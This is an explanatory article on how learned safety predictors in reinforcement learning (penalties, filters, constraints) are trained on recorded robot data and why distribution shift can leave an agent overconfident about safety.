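# How a learned safety predictor shapes an agent's data, and why an accurate one can make the agent overconfident

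## Safety predictors and the learning loop they enter

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Some trials cause damage. For example, a full-size humanoid robot learning to walk this way can wreck its sensors and motors in a single fall. One response is to train a second model, a *safety predictor*, to estimate whether a situation or an action is dangerous or will lead to failure, and to use that estimate to steer the program away from danger. Safe exploration is the wider problem of how a learning system can experiment without doing serious harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems.

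A safety predictor can score very well in tests and still leave the learner taking more risk than anyone expects. Understanding how this happens requires some vocabulary and a picture of the loop of data collection and training that includes the predictor.

### A robot on a ledge

A small wheeled robot drives along a narrow ledge, with a wall on its left and a drop on its right. The *agent* is the program that drives it. At each time step the agent receives a *state* (the robot's position, heading and speed) and picks an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning towards the wall. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. A *random policy* picks actions by chance, regardless of reward or danger. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, such as one point for every ten centimetres of progress. An *episode* is one run, which ends when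 the robot reaches the far side, falls, or runs out of time. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

Now suppose the surface is smoothest right beside the drop, so the robot gets the most reward where it is most likely to fall. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) simulated a similar task in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. Each move shifts the player by a hundredth of the hill's width, plus random noise of about the same size. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action with a neural network, soon learned to avoid falling. With further training it began always moving uphill, and it kept falling occasionally for as long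 as it trained. Agents with a safety predictor stopped falling within 14 runs.

### Three uses of a predictor

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) sorts methods that use barrier functions, which mark off a safe region of states, by whether the safety signal enters the reward, the choice of action, or the training objective. The same division works for learned predictors.

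The simplest way to use a safety predictor is to penalize reward. Lipton and colleagues train a "fear model" $F$ that outputs the probability of an approaching catastrophe, and they subtract $\lambda F(s')$ from the value the agent learns to expect when it moves into state $s'$. On the hill, where a step earns at most 1, they set $\lambda$ to 40. The agent can still take a dangerous step if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound is small when the best route stays close to the wall, but much larger, and so less useful, when the route runs beside the drop.

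A *safety filter* blocks or replaces an agent's action at the moment of choice. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the filter gives zero probability to every action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the agent draws from the rest. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. Other filters substitute an action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a second policy that serves only to reduce the predicted risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) changes the proposed action by roughly the smallest amount that meets its safety condition.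 In *FAITH* (2026), the filter also runs during training, and the policy learns from reward alone, so avoiding danger depends entirely on the filter. That filter's safety condition is a learned estimate with no formal guarantee.

The remaining use of a safety predictor is as a constraint in training. The algorithm maximises reward subject to a limit on predicted risk, typically by penalising that risk with a multiplier that grows while the policy exceeds the limit. The policy itself then learns to propose safer actions. Kushwaha and Biron note that such limits often hold only on average. A robot can therefore still fall even when its policy meets the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues combine a constraint with a filter.

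Thananjeyan and colleagues compared these designs, giving the same pretrained predictor to every method that could use one. Their filter with a recovery policy traded task successes against safety violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. But on two simulated tasks of pulling a block out from among others, the large advantage appeared only when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements. The researchers suspect that planning made up for errors in the predictor.

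### What the predictor estimates

"Dangerous" can mean several things. A predictor of immediate danger estimates whether the robot is failing at the current step. This is of limited use on a ledge, where a robot sliding towards the drop may be impossible to save even while all its wheels are still on the ground.

A predictor with a horizon predicts whether the agent will fail within the next $k$ steps, and $k$ can be too small or too large. Lipton and colleagues first used a short horizon on a pole-balancing task. In the bad runs, their model raised the alarm for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, when the agent could no longer correct course, so they lengthened the horizon to 20. Ju and colleagues, working with a simulated four-legged robot, got the best compromise at 25 steps, or half a second, and found that 50 steps made the predictor harder to train and too cautious in unfamiliar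 conditions.

A *safety critic* drops the fixed horizon and estimates the chance, or a discounted amount, of failure at any later time if the agent continues with a given policy. Srinivasan and colleagues define theirs by a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. With $\gamma = 1$, and episodes that end at the first failure, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller $\gamma$, $Q$ also shrinks as the failure gets further away, so a low score from a discounted critic can mean that failure is unlikely or that it is not soon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain fall three steps away scores 0.73 and a certain fall thirty steps away scores 0.04.

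The given policy matters as much as the discount, because a careful step near the edge is risky if a reckless driver takes over afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing their training data. Experience from an early random policy can make even cautious actions look unsafe because of what that policy did next, so they train the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, instead ask whether *any* policy could avoid every future violation from this state. A robot moving along the very edge of the ledge would pass that test, since a perfect driver could steer it back, even though it might still fall with an ordinary driver.

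Some predictors predict more than safety. The one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) forecasts whether the robot will finish its task in time, so both a crash and a harmless delay count as failures.

### Labels from recorded episodes

Training needs labeled examples, and recorded episodes supply them with almost no extra work, because a failure at the end determines the labels of the steps before it. If a robot falls at step 30 and the horizon is five steps, Lipton and colleagues would label the five states before the fall "dangerous" and the first 25 "safe".

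The rule is convenient because it doesn't require knowing why the robot fell, but it is also crude. If the skid that caused the fall began at step 20, the rule labels several states safe even though the robot could no longer avoid falling. It would also label the state at step 27 dangerous even if the robot could still have braked then.

One remedy is to leave out the steps between clearly safe and clearly failing, where the right label is doubtful. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), a drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, and did this 11,500 times across 20 indoor environments. The training set kept camera images from far away and from just before each collision, and left out those in between. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, do much the same with simulated humanoid falls. They label the first two-thirds of each sequence as safe and the last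 100 milliseconds as falling, and ignore the rest in training. This gives clean labels, but the predictor gets no training on the states where a warning would be most useful. Ju and colleagues keep the doubtful steps but give a "dangerous" label less weight the further it lies from the failure.

A safety critic needs only the failures themselves labelled, because the equation above passes the risk back one step at a time. Where no clear event marks the failure, people have to label it. Robot datasets usually record only whether a whole attempt succeeded, so *FailureSpot* (2026) adds labels for individual time steps, marking failure from the point where the robot stops making meaningful progress. People watching the agent can also label actions by blocking them.

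### Errors, accuracy and calibration

Once a threshold is set on the predictor's output, every case falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 steps on the ledge, 10 of which were dangerous.

| | Predictor's verdict: dangerous | Predictor's verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly dangerous** | correct warning: 4 | *missed hazard*: 6 |
| **Truly safe** | *false alarm*: 5 | correct pass: 985 |

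This report uses the terms "false alarm" and "missed hazard" because "false positive" has opposite meanings in the literature. Meng and colleagues use it for a false alarm, while Ju and colleagues use it for a missed hazard.

*Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts, here 989 out of 1,000, or 98.9%. The predictor reached this accuracy despite missing most of the hazards. A predictor that called every step safe would score 99.0%.

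Accuracy hides the same kind of difference in real comparisons. Ju and colleagues tested their predictor against their own version of the *SafeFall* predictor, on a robot that was randomly shoved on flat ground. Accuracy was almost identical, at 0.616 and 0.620, but their predictor missed fewer hazards (8.0% against 16.8%), raised more false alarms (7.4% against 1.6%), and warned about 30 steps before failure rather than 12. Error rates this low would normally imply accuracy above 0.8, so the figures are better read as a contrast between the two predictors than as absolute scores.

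A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, about 10% of the states to which it assigns a 10% risk lead to failure. A calibrated predictor can also be useless. One that outputs 1% for every step in the table is calibrated overall but does not distinguish between steps. Common training practice also distorts calibration. Because failures are rare, Lipton and colleagues fill half of each training batch with dangerous states, and Ju and colleagues fill four-fifths. If 1% of real states are dangerous, an ideal model trained on half-and-half batches will output 50% for a state whose true risk is 1%. Its scores can still rank states by danger, but they need rescaling before they can be used as probabilities.

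Both measures depend on the predictor and on the states it is tested on. The predictor in the table catches four hazards in ten. On a test of 1,000 steps, half of them dangerous, its accuracy drops to about 70%, though the predictor is unchanged. On the same steps, the predictor that always outputs "1%" underestimates the risk by a factor of fifty. This underestimate is *overconfidence about safety*, which means that the predicted risk is lower than the failure rate on the states the agent actually visits.

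The policy determines which states those are. A policy's *visitation distribution* describes how often the agent visits each state when it follows that policy. A robot that moves at random near the start of the ledge has a different distribution from one that races along the smooth edge. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the states a predictor was trained on and the states it is used on.

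### The loop

In its simplest form the process has five steps.

1. A random policy drives the robot, and the system records the states, actions and failures. These are *offline data*, gathered before the predictor is in use.
2. The designers label the recorded steps and train the predictor on them.
3. The agent acts on the predictor's output, through a penalty, a filter or a constraint.
4. The system records what the agent now meets. These are *online data*.
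5. The designers, or an automatic routine, retrain the predictor with the new records, and the process returns to step 3.

Few published systems follow this loop exactly. Thananjeyan and colleagues run the whole loop, but in their navigation tasks they begin by placing the agent in various locations and deliberately driving it toward the nearest obstacle. Ju and colleagues have no separate offline stage and cycle through acting, recording and retraining from the start. Keswani and colleagues train on a fixed dataset collected by an unknown policy and never retrain.

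The loop can go wrong at two points. One is step 3, where the predictor is applied to whatever states the agent reaches, including ones outside its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps risk below the chosen threshold, but the proof assumes that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. Some designers address this with critics designed to overstate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Retraining does not remove the problem, because a new predictor produces a new policy, which can visit different states. Lipton and colleagues account for this in an appendix by adding a term to their bound on lost reward, proportional to the gap between the visitation distributions before and after an update.

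The other point is step 5, where the predictor learns from records that its own earlier predictions helped to select. It is hard to tell from existing experiments how much this step matters in practice. On one of the block-extraction tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that skipping the offline pretraining hurt performance far more than skipping the online updates. However, they collected their offline data by steering the gripper towards the target block and adding noise to make toppling likely. A random policy would seldom produce so many useful examples of toppling.

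## What data from random behaviour contains and leaves out

Designers often train the first safety predictor on random behaviour because this data is the easiest to collect. A random policy needs no reward, no demonstrations and no knowledge of the task. Any robot that can execute commands can run one, and the recordings stay usable when the task changes.

A random policy also tries moves that a competent driver would never make. If the wheeled robot starts on the ledge a few hundred times and steers at random, the records will include sharp turns towards the drop. A predictor that has to judge bad proposals needs examples of them. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) cites similar evidence from board games, where language models learned how a game works better from random legal moves than from optimal ones. This is probably because a model trained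 on optimal play only has to learn which moves are good. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in Atari games, where a model trained only on a fixed expert's play typically breaks down once the agent strays slightly from the expert's path.

Random behaviour also fails often, which gives the predictor dangerous examples from the start. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, pushed a simulated ball around a small maze at random. In 16.8% of the recorded actions, the ball hit a wall or a block during the action or while braking afterwards.

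### An early example: the safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, pretrained a safety filter entirely on data from random actions. This data was meant to stand in for the logs of systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have plenty of logs but nobody can describe mathematically the policy that produced them.

The data came from four simulated tasks: moving a ball along a line or inside a cube, and flying a spaceship through a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Each task had 1,000 episodes. In each episode, the agent started at a uniformly random location and took uniformly random actions until it ran out of time or broke a safety limit.

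Their model does not classify states as safe or dangerous. It assumes that the designers can measure a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, and that they know its limit. A small neural network learns how one action changes the signal over one time step:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current signal, $\bar c(s')$ is the signal one step later, $a$ is the action written as a vector, and $g(s)$ is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action moves the signal. If the predicted signal exceeds the limit $C$, the safety layer replaces the action with the nearest one that meets the limit:

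$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.90, and one unit of action raises the signal by 0.1. A proposed action of 1 would take the signal to 0.95, so the layer cuts the action to 0.5. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

With this layer, the agent never broke a limit during training in ten runs of each task. Agents that relied on reward penalties alone broke limits in a significant share of episodes. Dalal and colleagues also tried retraining the model as the agent learned, found no benefit, and left it fixed.

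This design suits random data unusually well. Random starting points spread the data around the arena, and every step is a useful example even if nothing goes wrong, because the network learns how distances change. The designers also set each limit slightly inside the real boundary, which left room to brake. A robot that always starts in the same place and whose predictor has to learn from falls has none of these advantages.

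### How far a random walk gets

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a long ledge. At each step it moves one robot-length forward or back, with equal probability, and each run lasts 100 steps. How often does it reach the point 40 lengths ahead?

Forward and backward moves mostly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is about 10 lengths. The exact chance of reaching 40 follows from a symmetry. Take any run that reaches 40 and ends beyond it, and reverse every move after the first arrival. The result is an equally likely run that reaches 40 and ends short of it. Writing $S_{100}$ for the final position, this gives

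$$P(\text{reach } 40) = P(S_{100} = 40) + 2\,P(S_{100} > 40)$$

Suppose a robot starts at 0 and takes 100 steps, each forward or backward with equal probability. To end exactly at 40, it needs 70 forward steps and 30 backward ones, which has a probability of about 2.3 in 100,000. The probability of ending beyond 40 is about 1.6 in 100,000. The robot is equally likely to reach 40 and then end below it, so the probability of reaching 40 at any time is about 5.5 in 100,000. An agent that heads straight for 40 arrives every time, in 40 steps.

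| Distance ahead (robot-lengths) | Random runs that reach it, per 1,000 | Runs by an agent heading there that reach it, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 46 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 0.055 | 1,000 |

A dataset of 1,000 such runs holds 100,000 labelled steps, but there is about a 95% chance that none of them comes from 40 or more lengths ahead. It takes about 18,000 runs to expect one visit that far along, and one visit is little evidence of how dangerous that part of the ledge is. If one visit in ten ended in a fall, collecting 100 falls there would take about 18 million runs.

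The typical distance grows slowly as runs get longer, reaching 40 lengths only after 1,600 steps. Even this overestimates how far the robot gets, because it assumes that the robot never falls off on the way.

Published datasets have the same problem. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 91-step runs in a simulated world 64 units wide, with steps of up to 2.45 units. The two most distant points of a run were on average about 10 units apart when the agent chose every direction at random, and about 28 when each run favoured one direction. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery* attributes poor coverage in planning puzzles to random walks that keep returning to earlier states, and its remedy is to forbid such returns. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, random play does not get through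 the later stages of Atari games such as Hero, Frostbite and Qbert.

How much this matters depends on what the model has to learn. Sobal and colleagues found that a method that learned how the agent moves from one step to the next worked better on random data than methods that learned directly how to reach distant goals. That fits the success of the safety layer, which also predicts one step ahead. A safety critic is harder to train on random data because its estimate has to include failures in places the random policy rarely reaches.

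### Why a held-out test looks fine

Designers usually check a predictor by training it on part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. Suppose they hold out 200 of the 1,000 runs on the ledge. The chance that even one of them reaches the 40-length point is about 1%. The predictor could classify everything beyond that point as safe, or all of it as dangerous, and its test score would almost certainly be the same. Shuffling the runs and splitting them again doesn't help, because both parts come from the same random policy and so have the same gap.

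Dalal and colleagues tried collecting data with a policy that drew one random action per episode and repeated it throughout. The model's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer built on it performed worse. Presumably the repetitive data were easier to predict but contained less information about the effects of different actions. The researchers concluded that the safety layer's performance depends on how exploratory the data are, and that a low validation error does not necessarily mean a better layer.

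Researchers still train and test on random actions. Mootz and colleagues divided 3,000 random-action episodes into 1,600 for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They set each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*, a method that uses the scores of held-out hazards to limit the chance that a new hazard gets through. They chose a limit of 2%, and their three filters let through 1.8% to 2.1% of the test hazards.

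The guarantee holds only for hazards drawn in the same way as the calibration hazards. The researchers have not yet extended it from random actions to those a planner proposes, and leave this for future work. Even on random data, a filter can miss one type of hazard far more often than its overall rate suggests. One filter, which worked from a compressed version of the camera image that had lost the block, let through 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those the block caused.

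Still, the random data was useful for purposeful behaviour. When a planner steered the ball without a filter, 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter that refused the fewest safe actions, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The maze had only seven open cells, though, so random behaviour had few distant places to miss.

### Missing states, clumsy approaches and a skewed ratio

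The most obvious defect is that some states never appear in the data, and the only real fix is to collect data there. One way is to start some runs elsewhere, as in the safety-layer experiments. Another is to replace random actions with deliberate exploration. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied 31 simulated tasks and used an explorer that earned reward for reaching states on which its own models disagreed. It covered a maze far more evenly than an agent pursuing the task, and agents trained on its data were less likely to end up in unfamiliar states. But much of that data was irrelevant to the task, and on two hard tasks pure exploration data gave much worse results than task data. On one of them, combining exploration with pursuit of the task worked better. A real robot would also have to explore unfamiliar and possibly dangerous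 places before it had a predictor to protect it.

Data can also cover a region but contain only clumsy behaviour there. In the random walk above, a given stretch of ten moves has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all forward. The records near a drop will therefore contain many slow wobbles over the edge and very few fast approaches with late braking, although a trained robot is more likely to fall in the second way. The maze experiment has a similar mismatch, because each random action was a series of five pushes, which tend to cancel out, whereas the planner held one push for all five steps.

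*WorldGuide* (2026), a method for training robots to recognise failing attempts, combines two sources of failures. Noisy control and scripted errors produce coarse mistakes, such as knocking objects over. Half-trained versions of the robot's own policy produce subtler mistakes, such as letting go too early, in attempts that nearly succeed.

Data from clumsy behaviour also inflate a safety critic's risk estimates for careful steps, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues trained theirs on the filtered policy's behaviour. Data from very careful behaviour, by contrast, contain few examples of some actions that the filter has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on the behaviour of a policy whose only objective is safety. That policy may never grasp a bag, so the critic's training data contain few examples of a robot dragging a bag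 along a table.

The remaining defect is an untypical ratio of dangerous to safe examples. Suppose a calibrated predictor outputs risk $p$ on data in which a share $r$ of the steps is dangerous. If the share changes to $r'$ and nothing else does, the correct risk $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{r'/(1-r')}{r/(1-r)}$$

Hazards make up 16.8% of the maze data. For a careful agent that meets hazards in only 1% of its steps, a predicted risk of 50% should be about 5%, so the predictor raises too many alarms. For a reckless agent that meets hazards in half its steps, a predicted risk of 10% should be about 35%, so the predictor is overconfident about safety.

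This is the easiest defect to repair, provided the designers know the new ratio and the hazards look the same as before. The ratio keeps changing, though, as the agent learns to avoid failures. A correction formula also cannot supply data about a part of the ledge that the robot never visited.

### Two pretraining experiments

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, tested whether a classifier trained in one environment can protect an agent in another. They pretrained the classifier in a 10-by-10 grid with one moving obstacle, using data from 4,000 episodes in which the agent explored at random 60% of the time and otherwise took the action that looked best so far. They labelled a state unsafe if it led to a collision within two steps.

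The classifier then checked the agent's states in three new 15-by-15 grids. Whenever it flagged a state, a hand-written safe policy took over and either made the agent wait or moved it out of the obstacle's path. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision for two standard learning algorithms.

| New grid | Q-learning, no classifier | Q-learning, with classifier | SARSA, no classifier | SARSA, with classifier |
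|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| Task 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Task 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The classifier probably transferred so well because its inputs left out the agent's position. It received only the distance to the obstacle and the directions in which the agent and the obstacle were facing, so a state in a far corner of the larger grid gave it the same inputs as one from the original grid. This avoids the coverage problem only if danger depends on nothing but those inputs. If one stretch of a ledge were icy, a predictor without position as an input could not distinguish it from the rest of the ledge.

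The classifiers' test scores were a poor guide to how much they reduced collisions. Accuracy in pretraining was 0.92 with both algorithms. The F1 score, which combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.83 with Q-learning and 0.77 with SARSA. Yet collisions fell by a larger factor with SARSA in all three grids. The two algorithms also behave differently, so this doesn't show that the classifier with the lower F1 score was better. The results also don't separate the remaining collisions caused by missed hazards from those caused by failures of the safe policy.

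Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, relied much less on random data. They simulated a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone, both of which fail quickly under random actions. Only the first 5,000 pretraining steps were random, out of two million for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. After that, a safety policy collected its own experience while learning to avoid failure, and the simulator could start it in any state. In the next phase, a second policy explored, and the safety policy took over whenever the risk estimated by its critics was too high.

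On the cart, the researchers repeated the pretraining four times with different random seeds, and ran three explorations of 500,000 steps with each pretrained policy. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its three explorations, while the worst led to more than 25. Four policies are too few to estimate how common bad ones are, but the spread is large for policies pretrained the same way.

All the mistakes on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests that they had little training on those states. The exploring policy had different goals and went to states that the safety policy had seldom visited. Starting the pretraining runs from anywhere had evidently not provided enough training on those states. A more cautious switching threshold eliminated the mistakes for every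 seed, but the agent then reached far fewer of its goals.

### Data without failures

Random behaviour produces failures, but records from real operations may have few or none, because a person or an emergency system steps in first. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such records still contain states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose an operator grabs the ledge robot just as it skids towards the drop. The record ends with all four wheels on the ledge and no failure, so it gives a predictor trained on it no evidence that the skid was dangerous.

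The researchers took data for 17 simulated tasks and removed all but 100 unsafe examples per task, which they kept for checking. They then used three existing methods to train safe policies from this fixed data. The policies from the three methods met the safety standard in 0, 1 and 2 of the 17 tasks.

The remedy, PROCO, simulates the missing failures. A language model takes a description of the safety rule and writes a program that labels states as unsafe, deliberately making it stricter than the rule. PROCO checks this program against the 100 retained examples. A second model learns from the recorded data how the system moves. PROCO uses it to simulate short continuations from recorded states, with some noise in the actions, and keeps those that end in a violation. The predictor learns from these which states lead to violations. With this addition, the same three methods met the safety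 standard in 15, 12 and 8 tasks.

The improvement reduced performance. The average normalised reward of FISOR, the method that improved most, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of that loss is inevitable because the earlier policies earned their reward by breaking the rules, but a deliberately strict rule will also forbid some safe behaviour.

PROCO and the safety layer both need someone to state what counts as unsafe, as a description in words for PROCO and as a measurable limit for the safety layer. With that statement, a system can learn a good deal about danger from records in which nothing goes wrong. However, PROCO also learns its model of movement from the same limited records. In the navigation tasks, where movement was harder to predict, longer simulated continuations made the final policy less safe.

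## How a predictor changes the states an agent visits

States missing from the training data do no harm while the agent stays away from them. But the predictor partly determines which states the agent visits, so retraining the predictor can lead the agent into the missing ones.

### From one prediction to many visits

Suppose the ledge has two lanes. A step along the rough lane by the wall earns a reward of 0.8, and a step along the smooth lane by the drop earns 1. The designers subtract twice the predicted danger from the reward. If the predictor gives the rough lane a score of 0 and the smooth lane 0.15, a smooth step is worth 0.70 and the robot learns to keep to the wall. If retraining lowers the smooth lane's score to 0.05, a smooth step is worth 0.90 and the robot learns to drive beside the drop, so nearly all its visits move from one lane to the other. Lowering the score only to 0.11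 would move none of them, because a smooth step would be worth 0.78, still less than a rough one.

A heavier penalty makes the agent's choice of which states to visit more sensitive to the predictor. Lipton and colleagues used a multiplier of 40 on their hill, so a difference of 0.005 in predicted danger cancels a difference of 0.2 in reward. Their algorithm estimates the value of a state partly from the value of the next one, so a penalty in one state also lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it, and the agent may turn away many steps earlier. They also raised the multiplier gradually from zero during training, so the states the agent visits would shift even if the predictor never changed.

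A filter immediately changes which states the agent visits, because the policy doesn't have to learn anything first. If a filter blocks actions that score above 0.10, it will allow an action at the next step once the action's score drops from 0.11 to 0.09. Filters that adjust actions instead of blocking them respond more smoothly. Ju and colleagues correct actions with nearly the same formula as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but add a term to the denominator that grows with the disagreement among several separately trained critics. A correction of 0.2 when the critics agree can shrink to 0.1 when they don't. The critics tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, so the filter intervenes more weakly there. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by giving more weight to the most pessimistic critics.

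Small changes in behaviour add up over a run. Suppose a new policy differs from the old one in 2% of its choices. The chance that the two policies have made all the same choices is 82% after 10 steps and 13% after 100. In general, if two policies differ with probability $\delta$ at each step, the share of visits at step $t$ that go to different states is at most $1-(1-\delta)^t \le t\delta$. The actual share may be much smaller, because an agent will often return to its usual states after a different choice, as when a robot swerves and then returns to its lane.

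### Longer runs and detours

A predictor can also change how often an agent visits states for which its predictions stayed the same. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of falling at each step, and runs last at most 100 steps. Only 8% of runs survive the first 50 steps, and steps 51 to 100 make up 7% of the recorded steps. If a filter cuts the chance of falling to 0.5%, 78% of runs survive the first 50 steps, and steps 51 to 100 make up 44% of the records. The better the filter works early in a run, the more often it is used to judge late states, which random data rarely contain. A penalty can have the same effect. In the road-crossing game Freeway, a randomly exploring agent never got across in the time allowed, while Lipton and colleagues' agent learned to.

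Blocking a route also makes the agent visit other states more often. The agent that avoided the bridge between the lava pits took a longer route, and whether that was safer depended on what was along it. A false alarm in one lane can therefore cause a fall in another. If the predictor wrongly flags the wall lane and also misses a patch of ice by the drop, the ice is harmless until the false alarm sends the robot there.

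### When the executed action is not the proposed one

When a filter replaces actions, what the robot does can differ from what the policy proposes. Ju and colleagues call this *policy-filter mismatch*. Suppose the filter limits turns towards the drop to 10 degrees. Proposals of 12, 20 and 40 degrees all produce the same turn, the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The policy gets no signal that 40 degrees is worse than 12, so its proposals can drift further past the limit.

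This is a problem for the predictor too, because the records contain only the outcomes of executed actions. The predictor has to judge 40-degree turns without data on any. If it misses a hazard in some new state, the robot makes the full turn. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says an agent can come to depend on its filter but treats this as harmless if the filter stays on after training. That is reasonable for a filter that works everywhere, but a learned filter is in effect off wherever its predictor misses a hazard.

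Designers have to decide which action the learning algorithm should treat as the agent's choice. One approach treats the filter as part of the environment and attributes the outcome to the action the agent proposed. *FAITH* takes this approach and freezes the filter during each policy update, but the filter keeps learning between updates, so the environment is slightly different each time. The other approach treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

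Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing makes the estimated values flat across the blocked proposals, whereas when it is part of the policy, aliasing makes the training signal in the blocked direction exactly zero. The zero signal was more harmful in their experiments, but with a suitable remedy, putting the filter in the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment on a range of tasks.

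The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing completely stalled 4 of 10 training runs. A correction penalty removed the stalls, but crediting the executed action did not. Ju and colleagues use a similar penalty, the squared distance between the policy's average proposal and the filtered action. The penalty also helps their filter, which assumes that predicted safety changes linearly with the action. This approximation gets worse as corrections get larger.

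A filter added only after training creates another mismatch, because the policy was never trained in the states the filter leads it to. It can still be worth adding. Kushwaha and Biron ran 120 policies trained with other methods on new episodes, and certified a policy if the results put a low enough upper limit on its chance of an unsafe episode. 78 policies passed without a filter, and 114 passed with one added after training.

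### The two-term error bound

How much worse can a predictor get when the visits change? The 2018 version of Lipton and colleagues' paper answers this in an appendix. Let $F(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is truly dangerous and 0 if not, let $\hat F$ be the newly retrained predictor, and let $e(s) = |F(s) - \hat F(s)|$ be its error, which lies between 0 and 1. Let $\omega_{\text{old}}$ be the visitation distribution of the policy that collected the data, and $\omega_{\text{new}}$ that of the policy the agent learns from the retrained predictor. Then

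$$\sum_s \omega_{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; \sum_s \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s) \;+\; \sum_s \left|\omega_{\text{new}}(s) - \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\right|$$

To derive this, write $\omega_{\text{new}}$ as $\omega_{\text{old}} + (\omega_{\text{new}} - \omega_{\text{old}})$ and multiply by the error:

$$\sum_s \omega_{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s) + \sum_s \left(\omega_{\text{new}}(s) - \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\right)e(s)$$

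No error exceeds 1, so the last sum cannot exceed the total of the absolute differences.

The left-hand side is the error that matters once the agent uses the predictor. An ordinary held-out test estimates the *old-data error*, $\sum \omega_{\text{old}}\,e$. The *shift term*, $\sum |\omega_{\text{new}} - \omega_{\text{old}}|$, measures how much the distribution of visits has changed. It is 0 if both policies visit every state equally often and 2 if they have no states in common. The bound would still hold with half the shift term, because only states that gain visits can raise the error, and total gains equal total losses.

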